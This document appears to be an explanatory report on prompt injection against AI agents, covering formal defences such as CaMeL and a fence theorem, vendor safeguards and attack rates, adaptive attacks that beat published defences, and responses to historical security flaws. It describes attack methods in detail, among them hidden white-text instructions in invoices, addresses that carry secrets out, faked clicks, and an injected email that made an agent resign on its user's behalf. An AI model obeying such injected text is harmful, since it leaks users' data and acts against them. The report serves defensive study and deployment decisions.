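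The researchers make agents pass data to each other through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. This reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average. On a second benchmark, no attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% against agents that each used ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% against agents without it. However, these were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The better reason to trust the design is that its interpreter blocks a tool's output from entering another agent's instructions, whatever that output contains.

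### A definition of security borrowed from Spectre

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler measure, withdrawing an agent's tools once it starts to read untrusted content. The proof needs a definition of "secure" that a useful agent can meet. A traditional definition requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data, so an assistant that tells people when its user is free for a meeting would fail, even though the user wants it to share that information.

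Research on Spectre had already produced a more suitable definition, called relative security. A program is relatively secure if a processor that guesses ahead leaks nothing that a processor running every instruction in order would not also leak. Dongol applies this idea to agents by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and the same restrictions on its tools, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if any two secrets that an attacker can tell apart by interacting with it could also be told apart by interacting with the reference agent.

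Under this definition, the assistant may reveal when its user is free, because the reference agent also tells anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant fails if an injected instruction makes it add a password reset code to the reply, because the reference agent would never send the code.

### The fenced email summarizer

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which it doesn't need for this task.

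An attacker might send an email instructing the model to fetch a page from the attacker's website and include Alice's account number in the page's address. The test for relative security compares two runs of the agent with the same email, one with the account number 1111 and one with 2222. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's website receives a request for a different address in each run, so the attacker can tell the two numbers apart. The reference agent fetches no pages in either run and reveals nothing. The real agent is not relatively secure because it leaks information that the reference agent doesn't.

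Adding a monitor, a piece of ordinary software that every tool call has to go through, makes the agent relatively secure. When the agent reads the email, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the call. The attacker sees nothing in either run, and Alice still gets her summary.

The fence theorem extends this result to other tasks. If, by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call, then the agent is relatively secure for every plan. This holds no matter what text the model mistakes for an instruction. Dongol checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step.

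The fence has to be in place before the agent reads untrusted text. A programmer defending against Spectre can put a fence just before the code that would leak, but an injected instruction brings its own leaking step, which the model may carry out at any point after reading it. If the agent reads the email first and raises the fence later, the attacker can use the gap to steal whatever was already in the agent's memory, even if the fence goes up before the agent looks up the account number.

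Alice still got her summary because the task never needed the withdrawn tool. A task that requires replying to an email after reading it would fail if the monitor had withdrawn the sending tool. This failure doesn't lower the agent's relative security, since the reference agent has the same restriction and can't reply either. By this definition, an agent that can do nothing is perfectly secure, so a developer has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

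### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee covers less than a quick reading might suggest. It excludes:

- agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, because they have no fixed plan to compare with;
- attacks that do harm without revealing anything, such as deleting files or making Alice's summary misleading;
- teams of agents, and tools whose answers depend on the agent's question, such as a search engine that the attacker runs;
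- leaks through the timing of messages, and some leaks through their number;
- models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's refusals.

It also assumes that each injected instruction makes a single tool call. If an injected instruction can run a whole program, the developer must also sandbox that program. And the agent must not carry text from strangers into later sessions, where the monitor may have restored the tools.

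A fence can still be useful outside these limits. If the monitor has withdrawn the tool for deleting files, the model can't delete them, even if the theorem doesn't cover the attack. The first exclusion matters most in practice, because people value general-purpose agents for being able to decide what to do next based on what they have just read.

Dongol also examined a simplified version of CaMeL's records. In one example, the plan sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both are harmless constants, so the check lets them through, but the choice between them can reveal a fact about the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

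### Is it like falling for a scam?

OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully solved. (Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access.) The company calls guarantees that hold in every case "challenging" and expects to keep finding and countering new attacks for years.

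A later article, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), develops the comparison. A company that lets a customer service worker give refunds expects that some customers will lie and that the worker will sometimes believe them, so it limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI wants developers to treat agents the same way and ask what controls would apply to a human in that job. OpenAI doubts that filters can catch the more developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

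The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in how language models work. Users can learn to recognize scams, while only the developer can repair the model. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that people should accept agents that fall for tricks because humans do too.

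OpenAI is right about false claims. The email about the travel refund could fool a careful employee, and the two-situation argument applies to the employee as much as to the agent. The Decoder is right about a different failure, in which the model treats a stranger's text as if the user had written it. An employee who opens a letter knows that it didn't come from the boss, even if it sounds like the boss. A con artist also has to deceive each employee separately, while an email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, most of the successful emails worked on competitors' models too.

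The criticism that OpenAI shifts responsibility is only partly fair. The company is responsible for setting a refund limit and for most of the controls OpenAI recommends. But OpenAI's 2025 article also advises users to review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, which leaves part of the defence to people who may not understand the risk.

### Which agents have an unfixable flaw

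Current language models lack a trust boundary between instructions and content, and trying to build one into the model has so far only reduced the number of successful attacks. Developers can instead put a boundary in the agent's software, outside the model, as Chrome's developers did when they could not stop processors from leaking data. How well this boundary works depends on how much the user decides in advance.

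*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapted to each one. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify an action and the agent had to decide what to do from the content it read. One filter blocked every standard attack on a GPT-4o mini agent but let 28% through once the attacks adapted. Some of the defences that restrict an agent's actions remained effective against the adapted attacks.

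If Pat asks the agent to send Dana the March price list, the software can set the action and its details before the agent reads any email. No email can then add another action, so the flaw is fixed for this agent, even though its model can still mistake text in an email for instructions just as easily.

If Pat asks the agent to pay the amount on Dana's invoice, the software can set the action in advance but has to take the amount from the email. The attacker can't make the agent do anything except pay Dana, but can still try to change the amount. Checking it against the original order would catch a false figure. Without such a record, the two-situation argument applies, and the agent will either accept some false amounts or reject some correct ones.

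If Pat tells an agent to deal with whatever Dana's emails ask for, the agent's actions have to depend on what those emails say. Nobody can prevent this without also preventing the agent from doing what Pat asked. For this kind of agent, prompt injection is unfixable in principle, and developers can only limit the damage, for example by allowing a short list of harmless actions or asking Pat to approve each one.

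Nobody has a finished fix for prompt injection in general-purpose agents, whereas the main obstacle with SQL injection was updating installed systems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think these agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current kind of language model. Narrower agents can offer some guarantees, but Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave at least some details to the agent.

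## How developers and organizations have deployed agents despite prompt injection

General-purpose agents still have no fix for prompt injection, but developers have been releasing them since 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT. In agent mode, ChatGPT opens pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. Other developers also released agents with mitigations, while some security advisers told companies to restrict or block such agents.

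### How OpenAI looks for attacks on Atlas

Two months after the launch, OpenAI described a language model that it had trained to attack the Atlas agent. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that succeed. An attack takes shape in three steps:

1. The attacking model writes an injection, such as an email containing instructions for the agent.
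2. A simulator runs the agent on that email and returns a record of what the agent reasoned and did.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the email, and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version.

The model OpenAI uses to attack its own agent has an advantage over criminals because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. One attack it found began with an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, obeyed it and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacking model also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

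OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and adjusts the safeguards around it. In December 2025 the company released a newly trained version to all Atlas users. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can respond with the same process. It calls this a "discovery-to-fix loop", but each round reduces the risk without eliminating it, because the model still reads instructions and content as one sequence.

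OpenAI defends deploying the agent by arguing that it can do many everyday jobs in the user's own browser and that each round of testing makes attacks harder to carry out. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubted that the benefits justified the risks for ordinary users. He thought such testing could catch obvious failures but would not "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Both sides expect some attacks to succeed, but they disagree about whether the agent is useful enough to justify giving it people's passwords and accounts while that is the case.

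### Checking what the agent sends out

OpenAI also assumes that some injections will get past the model. Its 2026 article on agent design describes looking for a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, combined with a "sink", an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a stranger's email is a source, and opening a web address can be a sink because the address can carry private data, like the account number in the attack on Alice's email summarizer.

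ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when a web request would send a third party information the assistant learned in the conversation. When it detects one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, describes a related check that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already in a public index. Nobody can have written Pat's account number into an address that was public before the conversation began. In principle, a small leak is still possible, since an attacker with a thousand numbered pages in the index could learn a three-digit number, such as 437, by making the agent open the page with that number.

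Neither check would have stopped the resignation letter, because it gave no secret to a stranger. For actions like that, Atlas relies on asking the user. Nolan describes a "Watch mode" that requires confirmation before the agent sends a message or makes a payment. Confirmation works only if the user reads the request, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such requests passively, which would create "the illusion of oversight". Office users did much the same with the "Enable Content" button. Nolan also describes a "logged out mode" in which the agent browses without the user's accounts. This restriction protects the accounts even if the user isn't paying attention.

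### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started more cautiously by first releasing its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, as a research preview. It strengthened the safeguards before a wider launch in late 2025. Anthropic compared the two versions by testing them against an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

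With the original safeguards, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the older model Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.6% of the time against the new Claude Opus 4.5. With the improved safeguards, the rates were 2.0% and 1.4%. Improving the safeguards around the model helped much more than changing the model. Anthropic still called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent is immune.

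Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes two safeguards against prompt injection. One checks what a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Both are now on by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

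Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both layers. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, so the layers' misses may overlap more than they would by chance.

Google and Microsoft also combine several defences. Google trains its Gemini models on attacks, filters incoming content, removes suspicious links and asks users to confirm some actions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses filters and a technique that marks untrusted text for the model. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, uses ordinary software to control where information may go.

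### Published attack success rates

The attack success rates that laboratories publish have fallen a long way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of attempts to inject instructions through third-party content succeeded, down from 3.77%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, including those on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that runs competitions in attacking AI models. SecurityWeek reports that in a 2025 test with emails, an attack that repeatedly refined its text succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

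| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, with both safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same scenarios, without them | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Email test with refined attacks (2025) | 53.6% |

The tests in this table measure different things, so their results should not be read as a ranking. Even the same model can have very different rates on different tests. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 1.4% on Anthropic's browser test, did much worse on an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and one with 100 attempts 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success,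 at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rate of 63% suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

An agent's vulnerability depends just as much on its job. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company would therefore learn little about the risk of using an agent to browse websites from the programming result alone.

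Laboratories also count successes differently. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and five of the 100 succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all five successes were in one scenario and 50% if each was in a different one. OpenAI's 0.21% is an average per attempt, so it doesn't show how many kinds of task a persistent attacker could attack successfully.

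The result also depends on the attacker. In this test, OpenAI uses attacks from GPT-Red, the automated attacker it trains its models against, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's earlier test for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connections to other services. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a harder task, in which the attacker has to extract private information from conversations it hasn't seen.

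Anthropic's result of zero across 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents meet. An average rate also understates the danger of an attack that can be copied. At 0.21%, about two in a thousand different emails would work. An attacker who found one of those could send it to thousands of inboxes, and Anthropic warns that a single email could compromise every agent that summarizes it.

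Comparisons within one test are more useful. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1 is its most robust model yet on that benchmark. It seems clear that newer models are harder to attack.

### Twelve defences that adaptive attackers beat

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) tested twelve earlier published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

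One of the twelve defenses, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model is more likely to follow it. Another, spotlighting, is the technique Microsoft uses to mark untrusted text for the model. Attacks from a standard, fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that rewrote the attacks based on the results of earlier attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

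One successful attack on prompt sandwiching, a defense that reminds the model of the user's request, presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. The reminder didn't help because the attacker's task appeared to be part of carrying out that request.

In an online competition held by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants also found weaknesses, producing 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

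The tests gave attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes full access to the model. Some of the defences were also designed for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The results therefore don't predict how often a criminal would succeed against a commercial agent that combines several defences, but they do show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it.

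### More training attacks, weaker agents

OpenAI's method of training against an adaptive attacker should avoid some of this weakness, but its success depends on how varied the attacks are. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools that generate attacks for training, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

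He and colleagues trained copies of the same small model on each collection, then tried three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

The likely reason is that the attacks are repetitive. Once a tool has fooled the agent by saying the user's task is already finished, it keeps using that trick in different words. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these reward new wording rather than new tricks, so thousands of attacks may teach the agent to resist only one trick.

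The difference was only eight tasks (19 against 11) out of 40, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other comparisons.

He and colleagues then built a tool, PIPETTE, that earns an extra reward for finding a new kind of trick. They also trained the agent to keep working on the user's task, since an agent can otherwise learn to give up whenever it sees something suspicious. Fixed attacks almost never worked on the resulting agents, but attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. So a developer's claim to have trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the developer also shows how much the attacks differed.

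### Attacks on agents already in use

Researchers have kept finding prompt injections that work on agents people can already use. OpenAI describes one from 2025, an email that outside researchers reported to it. The email read like a routine message about a company restructuring and said that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees, the attack worked half the time.

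In early 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), in four of the browsers an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Browsers have had a rule against websites reading each other's data since 1995. Site Isolation strengthens that rule but doesn't help here, because the agent has legitimate access to both sites. Darinor thinks this should end the debate about whether browser agents are ready. But the results differed between products, which suggests that developers can reduce the risk.

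*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet.

Some attacks on agents exploit ordinary bugs. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from the user. Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently. The flaw is a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, and the developer can fix it by verifying the click. Anthropic's attack success rates would not have revealed it, because they measure whether the model obeys injected text.

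These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often criminals do it. OpenAI says the attacks it sees against ChatGPT mostly try to extract secrets from a conversation. It says most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses, but it can't count those it hasn't detected.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other safeguards limit what an agent can do, even if the model follows an injected instruction. The best-known rule comes from Simon Willison, who warned against combining three abilities he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the private data, and send it to the attacker.

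Pat's email assistant has all three. It can search the shop's inbox, it reads messages from strangers, and it can send mail. Suppose a stranger's email tells it to collect the shop's bank statements and forward them. Pat can block the theft by removing any one of the abilities, following the options that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for such an agent:

| Restriction | Why the theft fails | What Pat loses |
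|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from trusted senders | The assistant never sees the stranger's email | Help with messages from new customers |
| Open only part of the inbox | It can't reach the bank statements | Answers that depend on older messages |
| Send only to approved addresses | It can't send anything to the stranger | Automatic replies to new customers |

The restrictions have weaknesses. For example, if a criminal steals Dana's password, mail from Dana's trusted address is no longer safe. The last two restrictions would still work, unless Dana's address was on the approved list.

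Meta's "Rule of Two" turns the warning into a policy. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the rule allows an agent no more than two of the three properties in a session without human approval. Pat could keep all three abilities by approving what the assistant does. This is more flexible than removing one, but it brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

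Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security firm Pillar Security, says both rules help limit damage but aren't complete defences, because some attacks need only two of the properties. Suppose Pat's shop has another agent that answers comments on the shop's public web page and has no access to private data. A malicious comment can't make this agent leak private data, but it might make the agent promise everyone a refund in the shop's name.

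Fogel also warns that attackers can work within an agent's restrictions or change them. A company may limit an agent to a list of approved commands, but some attacks needed only those commands. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. A restriction is reliable only if an attacker can't do harm with the permitted actions and the agent can't edit the restriction.

### Limits in Chrome and ChatGPT

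Google has built a restriction of this kind into the agent in its Chrome browser. The agent may read only certain websites, and may click and type on only some of those. If Pat asks it to buy printer paper, it might be allowed to read a review site, and to both read and use an office supplier's site. A malicious review could not then send the agent to Pat's bank, because the bank's site is not one it may read or use. The review could still make the agent order the wrong paper, because the task requires it to act on the supplier's site.

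The protection from this limit depends on which sites are allowed. An agent that compares prices across the web needs a longer list than one that reorders from a known supplier, and each extra site gives an attacker another place to put instructions or another account to misuse.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT users who face a high risk of attack, restricts communication instead. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT doesn't send a live request to the attacker's server. If ChatGPT tried to open an address containing Pat's account number, the attacker wouldn't receive it. An injected instruction in a stored page can still make an answer misleading, and the user can't get current information such as today's prices. Those drawbacks help explain why the mode is optional. Most people would probably find the restricted product less useful, but an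 executive with confidential plans in the conversation may accept the limits for the added protection.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, which told companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen passwords and sensitive data going to AI companies' servers. Gartner also objected that the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security.

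Gartner also raised concerns that don't involve attackers. An agent might book the wrong flight, or an employee might have it complete the company's security training for them. Even a perfect fix for prompt injection wouldn't solve these problems, and Gartner said that organizations with little tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer.

The advice followed several warnings from security firms. A month earlier, Cato Networks had described HashJack, an attack that adds instructions to the web address of a genuine site. The site itself is harmless, but an AI browser that reads the full address may follow the instructions and show the user a fraudulent link.

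A company can block a browser on the computers it manages, but employees may use it elsewhere. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, expects people to try AI browsers at home and then use them at work, on personal devices or through browser accounts that sync between machines. He compares this with earlier technologies such as cloud applications and messaging (Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). Barr adds that websites can recognize an AI browser with a few lines of code, which would let attackers target those employees.

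Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable" and that companies should assess each AI service separately. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security favoured restrictions such as limiting which sites the browser can reach and scanning what it downloads.

These objections are plausible, but they rest on experience with other products rather than on measurements of what employees did after a ban. Some of the critics also have a commercial interest in controlled use, since Menlo Security sells browser protection. Leland (2026), who works for the browser company Island, has a similar interest, and argues in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line* that security teams struggle to see which AI tools employees already use.

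If employees secretly use agents despite a ban, that is a reason to check whether the ban works, but it doesn't show that allowing agents would be safer. If employees can open company email on personal laptops, a ban that covers only office computers leaves the email exposed to any agent they run at home. A company can close much of this gap by letting only managed devices connect to its accounts. Employees who need an agent for their work will still have a reason to get around the ban, unless the company offers them a restricted agent.

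## What decided each response, and what it implies for deploying an agent

Companies deciding whether to ban AI agents, restrict them or let them run can look at how organizations made the same choice about older systems. The Pentagon cancelled its internet voting system within weeks of a warning. Microsoft blocked macros from the internet by default 27 years after the first widespread macro virus.

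| Case | Why the flaw seemed unfixable | Main response | Years from warning to effective action | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A fix existed, but old websites lacked it | Went ahead | About 12 (1998–2010) | Queries that still join strings |
| Spectre | Tied to speed | Went ahead with mitigations | Under 1 for Chrome on desktops; no general fix for processors after almost 9 | Secrets in the same process as hostile code |
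| Email spoofing | No trust boundary, huge installed base | Went ahead with mitigations | About 16 (2008–2024) | Lookalike domains and stolen accounts |
| Office macros | Tied to automation that people use | Went ahead with mitigations, then restricted | About 27 (1995–2022) | Macros from trusted sources |
| Industrial controllers | No trust boundary, long-lived installed base | Restricted access | More than 20, and unfinished | Controllers reachable from the internet |
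| SERVE (internet voting) | No trust boundary on voters' computers | Stopped | Under 1 (2004) | Ballots returned by email or fax |
| Apple's photo scanning | Tied to the function, since the phone would search for anything on the list | Stopped | Just over 1 (2021–2022) | Nothing, because Apple never released it |
| Flash | Nobody showed that it was; new bugs kept appearing | Restricted, then stopped | About 10 (2010–2020) | Very little once the player blocked Flash content |

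Each count runs from an early public warning to the first measure that protected a large share of the people affected, except the count for SQL injection, which ends in the year attacks peaked. The start and end dates are both judgment calls. For example, the count for email would be 42 years if it started in 1982, when SMTP appeared.

The reason a flaw seemed unfixable does not predict how organizations responded. Email and SERVE both lacked a trust boundary, but email stayed in use and the Pentagon cancelled SERVE. Six other explanations predict the responses better, though each has a counterexample.

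### Dependence and substitutes

Prior dependence is probably the best single explanation of who stopped, because organizations find it hard to stop using something they already rely on. Only about 400 people had asked to be told when SERVE opened, and nobody had ever used Apple's scanner, but everyone with a computer used a processor that Spectre affected.

But Flash ended even though most desktop Chrome users still visited a page with Flash each day in 2014. And a lack of dependence does not make organizations stop. Estonia introduced online voting in 2005, when it had no online voters, and OpenAI released Atlas when no one depended on it.

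Flash had a substitute in HTML5, and SERVE's voters could still use the post. But the availability of a substitute doesn't explain the response to flaws in industrial controllers, because secure versions of their protocols have existed for more than two decades and few operators have bought them. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe one reason better protocols fail to spread, which is that a protocol may cost each adopter more than it returns until enough others have adopted it, so everyone waits. SSH and IPsec, two protocols for secure connections, avoided this problem because a firm gained by using them internally even if no other firm did.

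That account fits email sender checks better than it fits controllers, since a utility usually owns both ends of a controller's connection and could benefit without waiting for anyone else. Cost and fear of downtime, the barriers that operators reported to CISA, better explain the response to controller flaws.

### Who pays for a failure

Another explanation is economic. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson compared cash machine fraud in several countries. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but more effectively, and suffered much less fraud. In *The Threat*, Anderson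 reduces the problem to Alice, who guards the system, and Bob, who pays when it fails.

Email spoofing fits this pattern. Pat's supplier had to set up the sender checks, but Pat's shop would lose the money. Adoption rose when Google began refusing unauthenticated mail, which meant that senders were also harmed if they skipped the checks.

Organizations did not always do more when they would bear the loss themselves. Google wrote almost 450,000 lines of code for Chrome to isolate its users' secrets from one another, although the users would have borne most of the direct loss. Water utilities bear the loss when a tank overflows, yet many still left controllers connected to the internet.

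It is unclear who pays for harm caused by an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. That could be the model's developer, the company that built the application, the maker of a tool or the organization using the agent. The book points out that a person who approves the agent's last step may be liable while the designer of a faulty memory system is not, and that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

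Making the AI model's developer liable might change less than hoped. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which considers this rule in an economic model, notes that the developer might easily pass the cost on to the firms that use its AI model by charging higher fees.

Buyers also have trouble rewarding a safer product. Anderson and Moore explain this with used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would offer the average value, $1,500, but nobody would sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars would be for sale and the price would fall towards $1,000. A company choosing an agent is in a similar position when each developer publishes an attack success rate from a different test. A shared benchmark helps if the developers don't train for it.

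### One company's control of a default

Microsoft could protect most of its customers from macros in files from the internet by changing one setting. Google and Yahoo could similarly protect email users by changing which messages they accepted. No single company can make such a change for industrial controllers, which come from many manufacturers and stay in plants for decades.

However, Microsoft had the same control for 27 years without using it. This fits Anderson's argument about markets where the first product to become popular tends to win. A vendor in such a market needs outside developers to write software for its product, and security makes their work harder, so it is rational to ship early and get security right by the third version. Anderson and Moore add that vendors tend to strengthen security once they dominate the market, but that doesn't explain when Microsoft acted, because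 Anderson was already describing Word as the dominant word processor in 2001.

Agent developers also control their products' defaults, and they are still competing to make the product that others build on. If Anderson is right, customers should expect those defaults to favor convenience over security for now, which is what Gartner complained about in AI browsers.

### Reversible losses and visible attacks

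A bank can find a false payment and often reverse it, but election officials cannot remove altered ballots from the count. This difference helps explain why online banking continued and SERVE did not. It doesn't explain why the controllers stayed in use, because nobody can reverse a burst water main either. The risk of irreversible harm seems to have stopped a system only where stopping it also caused little disruption.

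Visible attacks also don't consistently explain when organizations act. US agencies issued repeated warnings after the attacks on water utilities in 2026, but macro viruses had been visible for 27 years before Microsoft changed the default. Chrome separated websites and the Pentagon cancelled SERVE without any known attack on either.

Criminals have begun to aim prompt injections at email agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on October 22. The emails carried fake invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, with a 10% discount that was about to expire. Each also contained an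 instruction for an AI agent, in white text one pixel high and in special characters that most programs do not display, so a person would see only an ordinary invoice fraud. These emails show that criminals are trying the technique, but not how many agents obeyed.

### What eight famous cases cannot prove

Eight cases can't cover the 64 possible combinations of six yes-or-no explanations. Some cases also fit several explanations at once. SERVE had few users, an existing substitute and irreversible losses, so its cancellation doesn't show which of these mattered most.

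The eight cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People remember Spectre because it was dramatic and macros because they caused trouble for decades. They are less likely to remember a flaw that experts called unfixable but someone quietly fixed, or a product that a company dropped after an internal review. The cases therefore cannot show how often such warnings are right, or how often stopping would have been the better choice.

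These cases are more useful as counterexamples, because one case is enough to show that an organization can restrict a widely used function without disaster, as Microsoft did, or that isolation can fail because of a single forgotten modem.

### The argument against deployment, again

The argument that an unfixable flaw rules out deployment depended on four premises: no fix would preserve the function people want, attackers would exploit the flaw despite mitigations, the expected loss would exceed the benefit, and not deploying was a real option.

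The cases weaken the first premise most. It may be literally true, since blocking internet macros and separating websites did not fix the flaws, but in both cases people kept nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, an email agent that only has to summarize messages can do its job without a tool for sending them.

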